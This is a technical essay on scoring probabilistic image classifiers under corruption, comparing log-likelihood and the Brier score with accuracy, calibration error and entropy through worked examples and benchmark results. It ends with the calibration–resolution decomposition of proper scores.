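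Suppose two classifiers sort heavily corrupted photographs into cats and dogs. Both pick the right animal in 60% of the images, but one always has a confidence of 0.95 and the other always has a confidence of 0.60. The NLL of the first classifier is

0.6 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.05) = 0.031 + 1.198 = 1.229

Its Brier score is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 on each image it gets right and 2 × 0.95² = 1.805 on each one it gets wrong, for an average of 0.725.

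| | Confidence always 0.95 | Confidence always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 60% | 60% |
| Linear score (higher is better) | 0.590 | 0.520 |
| NLL (lower is better) | 1.229 | 0.673 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.725 | 0.480 |

The two classifiers have equal accuracy. The overconfident one does better on the improper linear score, but the honest one does better on both strictly proper scores. On those two scores, the overconfident classifier also does worse than guessing with a probability of 0.5 for each animal, which gives an NLL of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.5.

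*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses decisions to explain what accuracy misses. Suppose a user acts on a prediction only if its probability exceeds a threshold θ. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If acting on a wrong prediction is four times as harmful as failing to act on a right one, θ should be 0.8. The paper's elementary score gives a penalty of 2θ for each wrong action and 2(1 − θ) for each missed one. At θ = 0.5 both penalties are 1, so the average penalty is the error rate. Every proper score for two outcomes is a weighted combination of these elementary scores. Accuracy uses only the threshold of 0.5, while a strictly proper score gives weight to thresholds across the whole range.

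Apply this to the two classifiers, with θ = 0.8. A user of the overconfident one always acts and is wrong 40% of the time, at an average charge of 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. A user of the honest one never acts and misses the 60% of predictions that were right, for 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Below a threshold of 0.60 or above 0.95, both users do the same thing and pay the same. The whole difference lies between those two values, where accuracy has no weight. Averaging the charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 0.3625 and 0.24, exactly half of the Brier scores in the table. (The factor of two arises because the table's Brier score counts both classes, and Dimitriadis and colleagues count one.)

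Ovadia and colleagues found the same problem with real networks. They rotated handwritten digits, or moved them sideways, by increasing amounts. Every method lost accuracy, and their accuracies were hard to tell apart, but their Brier scores diverged clearly. Stochastic variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered test digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the changes were large.

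### Why entropy or calibration error alone is not enough

Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, can't show whether a classifier's confidence is justified, because it is computed without labels. It ought to rise as images get worse, but a two-class classifier that always has a confidence of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199 whether it is right 95% of the time or 60%. It also isn't clear whether lower or higher entropy should count as better. Preferring low entropy rewards overconfidence, while a network that spreads its probability evenly over the classes for every image, however clear, would score best if high entropy were preferred.

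Entropy is the NLL a network would have on average if its predicted probabilities were correct. For the calibrated classifier above, both are 0.673. For the overconfident one, the entropy is 0.199 and the NLL is 1.229. This gap indicates overconfidence, but measuring it requires labels because NLL can't be computed without them.

Calibration error is also inadequate on its own, because uninformative predictions can be perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. As Ovadia and colleagues note, a forecaster can make it zero by ignoring the images and always predicting the frequency of each class. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about medical predictions. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is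 calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

On CIFAR-10, this forecast gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. We can compare it with a network that is right on 80% of images with a confidence of 0.85 and spreads the remaining 0.15 evenly over the other nine classes.

| | Always the class frequencies | Slightly overconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 80% |
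| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| NLL | 2.303 | 0.949 |
| Brier score | 0.900 | 0.358 |

ECE ranks the useless forecast first, and corruption makes that forecast look even better. The corrupted copies keep their labels, so the class frequencies are the same at every severity level, and the forecast's ECE stays at zero from level 0 to level 5. A plot of ECE against severity would make the forecast look perfectly robust.

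The usual ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. If a network gives cat 0.60, the ECE is the same whether the remaining 0.40 goes to dog or to truck. For this reason, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, reject it for images on which people disagree and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Brier score instead.

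### What propriety leaves open

Under a strictly proper score, the true probabilities do best on average, but no real network produces them. When all the competing forecasters are imperfect, two strictly proper scores may rank them differently, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) adds that there is no general guarantee about the ranking even for forecasts close to the truth. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from solar flare prediction. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those of Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because the agency had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

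This is a good reason to report more than one strictly proper score and to consider which suits the use. It isn't a reason to use accuracy instead, because accuracy can't settle the order either and ignores nearly all of the probabilities. Sometimes the choice of proper score makes no difference. With two outcomes, if one forecaster is at least as good as another at every decision threshold, no proper score can rank it lower. The classifier with a confidence of 0.60 has this advantage over the one with 0.95.

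A proper score mixes accuracy with calibration, which is another complaint against it. A classifier with a constant confidence of 0.95 that is right on 73.6% of images has a Brier score of 0.480, the same as the calibrated classifier that is right on 60%. Someone who sees only the Brier score can't tell whether the network recognises more images but is overconfident, or recognises fewer and is calibrated. The difference matters because overconfidence is often easy to correct and poor recognition is not, so accuracy belongs in the same table as the score. Splitting the score into parts, one of which measures calibration, separates the two cases more directly. But the mixture is also why the score works as a summary, since a measure of calibration alone would again reward a forecaster who always states the class frequencies.

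Some users need only the order of the confidences, not the probabilities themselves. For example, a hospital with enough staff to re-check half of its images wants the wrong predictions to fall in that half. Suppose its classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on half of the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.97 on the other half, where it is right 40% of the time. Its accuracy is again 60%, and its NLL is high, at 1.523. But if the staff re-check the images with a confidence of 0.97, the accuracy on the rest is 80%. The calibrated classifier with a constant confidence of 0.60 would not help them choose which images to re-check.

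For this hospital a ranking measure is the better choice. One such measure is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here would plot the share of right predictions above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong predictions above it. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the curve stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. This is a problem if the rule is to re-check every image with a confidence below 0.80, because the classifier with 0.99 and 0.97 would never trigger a check. A fixed quota is also awkward under dataset shift, because more images need checking if they get worse, and the hospital can't tell from the order alone how many more.

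### When the corrupted image no longer shows its class

The objection most specific to corruption is that it can seem unfair to penalise a network for missing the label "cat" when heavy corruption has reduced the cat to a smudge.

The definition of propriety already covers corrupted images. Let x̃ be a corrupted image and q(x̃) the distribution of original labels among all images that could have produced it. The average score of a network f is the average of S(f(x̃), q(x̃)) over corrupted images, and if the score is strictly proper, each term is smallest when f(x̃) = q(x̃). In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, Gruber (2024) states the general result that the conditional distribution of the label given the input minimises the expected loss.

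For example, suppose heavy blur makes 100 photographs nearly identical, and 60 of them were cats and 40 were dogs. The best forecast for each is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, which gives an average NLL of 0.673 and an average Brier score of 0.480. The best achievable score is therefore no longer zero, and it probably gets worse with severity. Part of the rise in NLL between level 1 and level 5 may come from information lost in the images rather than from worse forecasting. Methods can still be compared on the same images, because this minimum is the same for every method and cancels when we subtract one score from another.

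Whether it would be better to have people relabel the corrupted images depends on how one uses their answers. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used CIFAR-10H, for which about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. They fitted the temperature of a ResNet-50 to three kinds of label and measured the ECE against labels drawn at random from individual people's answers.

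| Labels used to fit the temperature | Temperature | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 2.03 | 4.29% |
| All the votes, as a distribution | 3.18 | 1.51% |
| One randomly chosen person's answer per image | 3.17 | 1.53% |

One random answer per image works as well as all 51, because over thousands of images the answers reproduce the true mixture. The majority vote does worse because it turns every 60–40 split into a certainty. The original labels of corrupted images work like the random answers, since 60 of the 100 smudges are labelled "cat" and 40 are labelled "dog". If people relabelled the smudges by majority vote, all 100 might become cats, and a network that was certain of "cat" would then score better. Tao and colleagues used clean images, but this reasoning doesn't depend on where the ambiguity comes from. I think it is the main reason to keep the original labels.

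It is harder to say how much ambiguity corruption creates. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, ran four networks on the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C at levels 1, 3 and 5. On average, the predictions disagreed with the true label between 8.3% and 75.0% of the time, depending on the type and level. Some of the changed predictions look reasonable. For example, as contrast drops, a dog loses the detail of its fur and snout until it resembles a black cat. In general, predictions shifted towards frog under heavy noise, and often towards cat under blur.

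But these voters are networks, so the rates combine lost information with the networks' own weaknesses. Some of the disagreement existed before any corruption. For frost at level 1 the rate is 10.1%, but only 2.8% among images that all four networks had classified correctly when clean. In two 2017 papers, people also coped with corruption better than networks trained on clean images. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, moderate noise sharply reduced the accuracy of three networks but barely affected human observers. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* also found a large gap, but most of it closed once the networks had trained on distorted images, except at the strongest distortions. This result and the gains from adapting to unlabelled test images suggest that most of the images still contained the information needed to classify them.

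Replacing the original labels with the votes of networks would therefore be a mistake. A proper score is best, on average, for a forecast that matches the distribution of the observations used to compute it, so a network would score better by making the same mistakes as the voters. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes how errors in observations can lead to the wrong choice of best forecast. Labels from networks can also differ greatly from human ones. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label artificial digits, each made by blending two digits, that a network had already labelled. The most popular human answer differed from the network's top class in about 33% of the images. For ordinary handwritten digits, it differed from the original label in about 3%.

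Networks' uncertainty also differs from people's on clean photographs. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight networks with the CIFAR-10H annotators. On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks chose the same class while the people disagreed. This figure exaggerates the problem, because one dissenter among about 51 people counts as disagreement, and eight networks have fewer chances to produce one. But the rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement was also modest, at 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10H and a dataset of facial expressions.

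A network could predict the original labels as well as the corrupted images allow and still assign high uncertainty to different images than people do. Whether to score it against the original labels or human answers depends on its use. A car's camera system has to identify what is actually on the road, even in fog, and the original label records that. A tool that decides which images need a second human opinion should be scored against answers from people who have seen the corrupted images.

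## Where the log-likelihood and the Brier score disagree

The NLL and the Brier score can rank imperfect networks differently because they penalise the same error by different amounts. The penalties differ most when a network gives the true class almost no probability. Corruption makes such cases more common, so the choice of score matters most at the highest severity levels.

### The two formulas and their scales

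The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, as Machete recounts in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011). For image n, pₙ(k) is the probability of class k, yₙ is the true class, and δₙ(k) is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Over N images,

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(yₙ)

Brier score = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ [pₙ(k) − δₙ(k)]²

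The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both zero for a network that is always certain and always right. The Brier score can't exceed 2, which it reaches when the network puts all the probability on one wrong class. Half of that penalty is for the probability missing from the true class, and half is for the probability placed on the wrong one. The NLL has no upper limit. The table gives the penalties for a single image when there are two classes.

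| Probability of the true class | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.620 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.960 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 1.996 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 2.000 |

Each time the probability on the true class falls by a factor of ten, the logarithmic penalty rises by 2.3, but the Brier penalty hardly changes once that probability is below 0.01. According to the slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a summer-school competition, a single image with a probability of 0.001 on the true class can outweigh dozens of good predictions. Its logarithmic penalty is about as large as the total for 66 images on which the true class gets 0.9.

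The two scores differ in a second way when there are three or more classes. The NLL depends only on the probability of the true class, a property called locality, while the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose a network gives cat a probability of 0.6 for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. The NLL is 0.511 however the other 0.4 is divided. The Brier score is 0.320 if all of it goes to dog and 0.178 if it is spread evenly over the other nine classes.

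A forecast can therefore get a better Brier score by giving the true class less probability. Suppose the true class is cat. A network that gives cat 0.5 and dog 0.5 has a Brier penalty of 0.50, while one that gives cat 0.4 and spreads 0.6 evenly over the other nine classes has a penalty of 0.40. Their logarithmic penalties are 0.693 and 0.916, so the first network does better on log-likelihood. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* warns that nonlocal scores can produce "unfortunate" evaluations, and this seems to be one for someone who cares only about the probability of what happened. Someone who has to plan for the alternatives might reasonably disagree, because the first network gave one wrong class as much probability as the right one.

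A uniform guess over K classes is a useful reference point for both scores. Its NLL is ln K, and its Brier score is

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)(1/K)² = 1 − 1/K

| Classes | NLL of a uniform guess | Brier score of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 2.303 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 6.908 | 0.999 |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets each have the same number of images in every class, so no constant forecast does better than a uniform guess. An NLL of 2.5 is worse than a uniform guess on CIFAR-10 but would be respectable on heavily corrupted ImageNet. A Brier score of 0.95 is also worse than a uniform guess on CIFAR-10, but slightly better than one on ImageNet.

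### Two versions of the Brier score

Some authors, including Machete, divide the Brier score's sum over classes by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues also do this in the equation that defines the score in their 2019 benchmark. For two classes, the result equals the version common in weather forecasting, which counts only one of the two outcomes.

Ovadia and colleagues' equation divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but the scores in their tables must be the undivided sums. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could not exceed 2/1,000, or 0.002, yet their ImageNet values run from 0.503 to 0.938. On CIFAR-10 the limit would be 0.2, and most of their values are above it.

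Dividing the Brier score by the number of classes doesn't change rankings within one dataset, so the published conclusions still hold. But a reader who follows the published equation and computes a divided score for a new network on CIFAR-10 will get something like 0.04, compare it with the published 0.4, and wrongly conclude that the new network is ten times better. Scoring a uniform guess shows which version is in use, because on CIFAR-10 it should get 0.9 without the division and 0.09 with it.

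### How a few disasters reverse a ranking

Suppose forecasters A and B each predict one of two classes. A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 99% of images and 0.000001 on the remaining 1%. B gives it 0.8 on every image.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 2.00 = 0.040 | 0.080 |
| NLL | 0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 13.816 = 0.242 | 0.223 |

A has the better Brier score and B has the better NLL. Both scores are strictly proper and correctly calculated, but the number of good predictions needed to offset one disaster differs between them. On an ordinary image, A gains 0.06 over B in Brier score and 0.118 in logarithmic score. On a disaster, A loses 1.92 and 13.6 respectively. A has 99 ordinary images per disaster, which is more than the 32 it needs to match B on the Brier score but fewer than the 115 or so it needs on the NLL.

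This reversal comes entirely from the two scores' different penalties for very small probabilities. Locality plays no part, because with two classes the probability of the true class determines the probability of the other.

Now let the share of disasters grow, as it might with severity. To keep the arithmetic simple, B stays as it is.

| Share of disasters | A's Brier score (B: 0.080) | A's NLL (B: 0.223) | Better on Brier | Better on NLL |
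|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.174 | A | A |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.242 | A | B |
| 2% | 0.060 | 0.380 | A | B |
| 5% | 0.119 | 0.791 | B | B |

The NLL ranking changes when disasters pass 0.86% of images, but the Brier ranking doesn't change until they pass 3.0%. The two scores therefore give the same ranking at the mildest and harshest corruption levels and opposite rankings in between. When disasters reach 5%, A's NLL is worse than the 0.693 of a uniform guess, even though A is right on 95% of images and its Brier score is far better than the uniform guess's 0.5.

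Corruption makes a real network misclassify more images and, if the network stays confident, assign less probability to the true class in each error. Both effects raise the NLL, which is roughly the number of errors times the average penalty per error. Once the network is confidently wrong, the Brier penalty for each error is already close to the maximum of 2, so the Brier score then rises mainly with the number of errors.

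### Worse than a uniform guess

The two scores disagree about the plain softmax network that Ovadia and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They scored each method on 80 corrupted test sets (16 corruption types at five levels) and published the quartiles. At the harsher quartile, the plain network's NLL is 2.356 and its Brier score is 0.747. (The table labels the NLL quartiles in reverse, so the harsher one appears as the 25th.) A uniform guess would get 2.303 and 0.900. The network's NLL was therefore worse than a uniform guess's on about a quarter of the corrupted sets, while its Brier score at the corresponding quartile was still clearly better.

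A hypothetical network shows how both can be true. On 60% of images it is right and gives the true class a probability of 0.95. On the other 40% it gives one wrong class 0.9 and the true class 0.003. Its NLL is 2.35 and its Brier score is 0.72, close to the published pair. For choosing a single class, this network is much better than a uniform guess, which is right 10% of the time. But it would badly mislead anyone who relied on its small probabilities, for example to rule out classes, because it nearly rules out the true class on 40% of images.

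A network can therefore have a poor NLL and still recognise some images. Temperature scaling can't change which class ranks first, yet it lowers the NLL at the harsher quartile to 1.685, even though Ovadia and colleagues chose the temperature on clean images. The plain network's predictions for the corrupted images were informative but far too confident.

In the 2019 benchmark, the two scores disagree most in a test on advertising data, where the task is to predict whether a user will click. The network trained with stochastic variational inference (SVI) has a Brier score of 0.512, about the same as a uniform guess, but an NLL of 7.479, more than ten times that of a uniform guess. Both values are the same at all three quartiles. One would expect these values from a network that always gives "no click" nearly all the probability. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, and each would have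 a Brier penalty of about 2, which gives an average of 2 × 0.256 = 0.512. Each click would also have a logarithmic penalty of about 29, which means the network gave it a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Ovadia and colleagues left this network out of their plots because it did so badly.

Most disagreements about rank in this benchmark are smaller. At the milder CIFAR-10 quartile, SVI has a better NLL than the plain network (0.533 against 0.578) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.250 against 0.243). The deep ensemble ranks first on both scores at every quartile, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, so the choice of score here affects only the order of the methods below it.

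### Different leaders under heavy noise

In a more recent experiment, the choice of score does change which method wins. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) proposes stochastic activation switching. An activation function is the simple nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. With stochastic activation switching, each unit randomly uses one of two activation functions on each pass, and the prediction is the average of five passes. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that it never sets units to zero.

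They compared it with four other methods on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. One of these, test-time augmentation, averages a network's predictions over five randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. The table gives the results at severity level 5, with a uniform guess added for reference.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation switching | 16.98% | 2.980 | 1.085 |
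| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.22% | 3.548 | 1.012 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 11.44% | 3.863 | 0.970 |
| Test-time augmentation | 11.51% | 4.011 | 1.089 |
| Deep ensemble | 15.87% | 4.012 | 1.045 |
| Uniform guess | 10% | 2.303 | 0.900 |

Activation switching ranks first on the NLL and fourth of five on the Brier score, while the Laplace approximation ranks third on the NLL and first on the Brier score. The exponential of −NLL is the geometric mean of the probabilities a method gives the true class. It is 5.1% for activation switching and 2.1% for the Laplace approximation, both below the 10% that a uniform guess gives.

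So the uniform guess beats all five methods on both scores. The top method in this table is only the least harmful, and a user who knew the images were this noisy would do better to ignore the probabilities.

The best method also depends on the score at level 1, where the methods are still useful. The ensemble has the best NLL (0.486, against 0.521 for activation switching), while activation switching has the best Brier score (0.217, against 0.220 for the ensemble). At level 3, Monte Carlo dropout is best on both.

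These numbers are weak evidence. According to the appendix, every method except the five-member ensemble was run with a single random seed, although the main text mentions three seeds for CIFAR-10. The corruption results have no error bars. The Brier difference at level 1 is 0.003, which is smaller than the spread of 0.005 in the main results for activation switching on clean images. The test also covers only one corruption type.

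Two of the baselines also have oddly low accuracy. At level 1, the Laplace approximation is right on 28.3% of images and test-time augmentation on 29.2%, while the ensemble is right on 85.0%. Both baselines start from an ordinary trained network, much like a single member of the ensemble. A last-layer Laplace approximation normally changes the top class on few images, so a fall of more than 50 points suggests a fault in how the baselines were run. If so, we can learn little about the Laplace approximation from its first place at level 5. The table still illustrates that the two scores can produce different winners from the same predictions.

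The paper's Brier scores must be sums over the classes, without dividing by the number of classes, since several exceed 1. But it also reports a score of 0.178 for activation switching on MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes, at an accuracy of 66.9% and a low calibration error. That is too low for such a sum. A fully calibrated network's expected score on an image is one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. The sum of squares is never more than the network's confidence, and its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its average score can't be below 1 − 0.669 = 0.331. The reported score is also too high to have been divided by the number of classes, since that would give at most 0.02. It probably comes from another version of the Brier score, perhaps one that counts only the top class.

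### Clipping

A computer can round a very small probability to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and in one common 16-bit format below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the true class of even one image gets a zero, the NLL of the whole test set is infinite. Many programs prevent this by replacing every probability below some floor ε with ε, which limits the penalty for each image to −ln ε, or 16.1 for a floor of 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 for a floor of 10⁻¹⁵.

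The choice of probability floor can decide a ranking. In its worst errors, forecaster A gave the true class a probability of 0.000001. With a floor of 0.00001, A's NLL falls from 0.242 to 0.219, which is better than B's 0.223, while its Brier score stays at 0.040. The order of the two forecasters under NLL therefore depends on the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand, and 10,000 images are too few to show which probability is more accurate.

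It is usually possible to avoid the problem by working with logits instead of probabilities. For a single network,

−ln p(y) = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(y)

A program can compute the log-likelihood without taking the logarithm of zero by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. The same method works for the logarithm of the probabilities that ensembles and dropout average over several passes.

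The Technical University of Denmark advises entrants in its competition never to output an exact zero, and to clip the probabilities and then renormalise them so that they add up to one. Renormalising has little effect unless the floor is large. With 1,000 classes and a floor of 0.001, clipping the output of a network that is certain of one class gives probabilities that add up to almost 2. Renormalising then reduces the network's confidence to 0.5, so it receives a log-likelihood penalty of 0.69 even when it is right. A forecaster that wants protection against very large penalties should accept a worse score on the other images.

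If competitors apply a minimum probability to their own predictions, that floor is part of the forecast and also affects the Brier score and calibration. A floor hidden in the scoring code improves only the reported NLL. Papers should state which floor they used, if any, and apply the same one to every method.

### Averages over severity levels

Because the NLL has no upper limit, the most severely corrupted test sets can also dominate an average over severity levels. For the ensemble in the Gaussian noise experiment, level 5 contributes 60% of the NLL summed over levels 1, 3 and 5, compared with 50% of the Brier score.

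Monte Carlo dropout and activation switching show what this does to a comparison.

| Severity level | NLL, dropout | NLL, switching | Brier, dropout | Brier, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.243 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 1.889 | 2.165 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 3.548 | 2.980 | 1.012 | 1.085 |
| Average | 1.985 | 1.889 | 0.670 | 0.690 |

Dropout has the better NLL at two of the three levels, but activation switching has the better average because its lead at level 5 is about twice its combined deficit at the other two. At level 5 both methods are worse than a uniform guess, so their behaviour on images where neither should be used determines the ranking by average NLL. Dropout has the better average Brier score.

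Reporting each level separately solves most of this. If a single number is necessary, the median over the test sets is less sensitive to the harshest ones, although it can hide a severe failure on one of them. Ranks can also be combined instead of scores. The Technical University of Denmark ranks its competitors on four measures, including the NLL and the Brier score, and adds up points for each place (a Borda count). A terrible NLL can then do no more than put a competitor last on one measure. However, ranks don't show the size of each lead, and adding or removing a third method can change the order of the other two.

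### Choosing between them

Machete compares the scores by the kind of error each one favours. Suppose the true probability of a cat is 0.8, and one forecaster says 0.9 while another says 0.7. Their expected Brier scores are equal, because the expected Brier score depends only on the size of the error. Their expected NLLs are 0.545 and 0.526, so the more cautious forecast scores better. Machete proves that for two outcomes this holds whenever the errors are equal and opposite, unless the true probability is exactly 0.5. A cautious forecast can have the better NLL even when its error is slightly larger. If the first forecaster says 0.89 instead, that forecaster has the better Brier score but still the worse NLL.

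When two forecasts are both too cautious, the less vague one does better on both scores because it is closer to the truth. But networks are usually overconfident on corrupted images, and the NLL penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Machete writes that choosing a score "amounts to deciding preferred departures" from the ideal forecast, and recommends the logarithmic score for seasonal drought forecasts because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short.

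*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also argues for the logarithmic score when judging models of extreme weather. The arithmetic supports this. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, the expected Brier score gets worse by only 1%, from 0.0198 to 0.0200, while the expected NLL rises by 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092. Ovadia and colleagues list this insensitivity to the probabilities of very rare or very frequent events as the drawback of the Brier score.

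They say the NLL has the opposite drawback, that it can overemphasise tail probabilities, and cite *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006). That chapter describes an early competition in probabilistic prediction that scored entries on both their single best guesses and their probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

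The two scores differ in how they weight the decision thresholds from the previous section. For two outcomes, the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold θ at which a user might act. The logarithmic score weights them in proportion to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so a threshold of 0.99 gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 0.5. Users who act only when nearly certain, or who need to rule out an outcome, therefore have reason to care about the NLL, but the extreme thresholds hardly matter for sorting holiday pictures in a photo library.

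*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) builds measures of uncertainty from different scoring rules. It finds that in selective prediction, where a classifier may decline to answer, the scoring rule should ideally match the loss of the task.

The NLL also has a direct interpretation that the Brier score lacks. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* notes that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that is local, and that one can read it as an amount of information in bits. The paper therefore recommends always including this score. In the first comparison of A and B, the NLLs differ by 0.0193 per image, or 0.028 bits. Over 1,000 images the difference adds up to 19.3, so B gave the full set of observed labels over 200 million times the probability that A did.

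That interpretation assumes the labels are right. If A's worst predictions were all on mislabelled images, A would have been right to rule out the recorded class, and would have lost to B because of mistakes in the test set. The Brier score limits how much each wrong label can worsen a model's result, which may be the best practical argument for using it on large image collections.

When the two scores disagree, the probabilities given to the true class usually show why. It helps to publish, for each severity level, the share of images on which this probability is below 0.01, 0.001 and so on. A person can then check whether the worst images are mislabelled or unrecognisable. The network is clearly at fault only when the label is correct and the object is plainly visible.

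Tuning can also favour one score. Ovadia and colleagues chose the settings of their CIFAR-10 methods by log-likelihood on clean validation images, and temperature scaling normally minimises the NLL too. The Technical University of Denmark suggests that its competitors try fitting the temperature to the Brier score instead. Anyone who compares methods on both scores should state which one the methods were tuned on, since a method tuned on the NLL may have a worse Brier score than if it had been tuned on the Brier score.

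## Calibration and resolution: which part of the score worsens

The Brier score or the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can rise under corruption because the network has become worse at telling images apart or because its probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies. Every strictly proper score splits exactly into terms that measure these two causes.

### Splitting the Brier score

Group the images by their predictive distribution p, and let c be the class frequencies that actually occur within a group. As in the proof that the Brier score is proper, the average score within the group is Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ cₖ². Writing E for the average over all images,

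Brier score = E Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)² + 1 − E Σₖ cₖ²

Now let c̄ be the class frequencies in the whole test set. Since c averages to c̄, the last term obeys the usual rule for variances: E Σₖ cₖ² = Σₖ c̄ₖ² + E Σₖ (cₖ − c̄ₖ)². Substituting this gives

Brier score = [1 − Σₖ c̄ₖ²] − E Σₖ (cₖ − c̄ₖ)² + E Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)²

The Brier score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall class frequencies. Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in the classes they contain. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the clearer names "discrimination" for resolution and "miscalibration" for reliability.

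For a yes-or-no event, we can count just one of the two outcomes, which halves every term. Suppose half of the forecasts are 0.9 and the event follows 70% of them, while the other half are 0.6 and the event follows 50% of them. The overall frequency is 0.6.

- Uncertainty: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240
- Resolution: ½ (0.7 − 0.6)² + ½ (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.010
- Reliability: ½ (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.025

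The Brier score is 0.240 − 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.255. These forecasts distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, but they are so overconfident that always forecasting 0.6 would give a better score, 0.240. Recalibrating them by replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.5 removes the reliability term and lowers the score to 0.230.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. Let e(q) = S(q, q) be the expected penalty for forecasting the true probabilities q, and let d(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q) be the extra penalty for forecasting p instead. Then

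average score = e(c̄) − E d(c̄, c) + E d(p, c)

For the NLL, e is the entropy and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The example above has an NLL of 0.673 − 0.021 + 0.087 = 0.739. Reliability is 2.5 times as large as resolution in the Brier score but about four times as large in the NLL, so the two scores can disagree about whether a gain in resolution outweighs a loss of calibration. Bröcker points out that propriety alone doesn't determine how miscalibrated forecasts rank, even when one forecast contains all the information in the other.

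### What changes under corruption

Corruption does not change the class frequencies, so the uncertainty term is the same at every severity level. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this term equals the score of a uniform guess (a Brier score of 0.9 on CIFAR-10). Any rise in the score must therefore come from lower resolution, worse reliability or both.

A simple example is a network that classifies images into ten equally common classes with accuracy a. On every image, it gives its predicted class probability r and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. When it is wrong, each of those nine is equally likely to be the true class. Its resolution is (10/9)(a − 0.1)² and its reliability is (10/9)(r − a)². The table compares such a network on clean images with two networks on corrupted ones.

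| | Clean images | Corrupted, network X | Corrupted, network Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Resolution | 0.711 | 0.178 | 0.278 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
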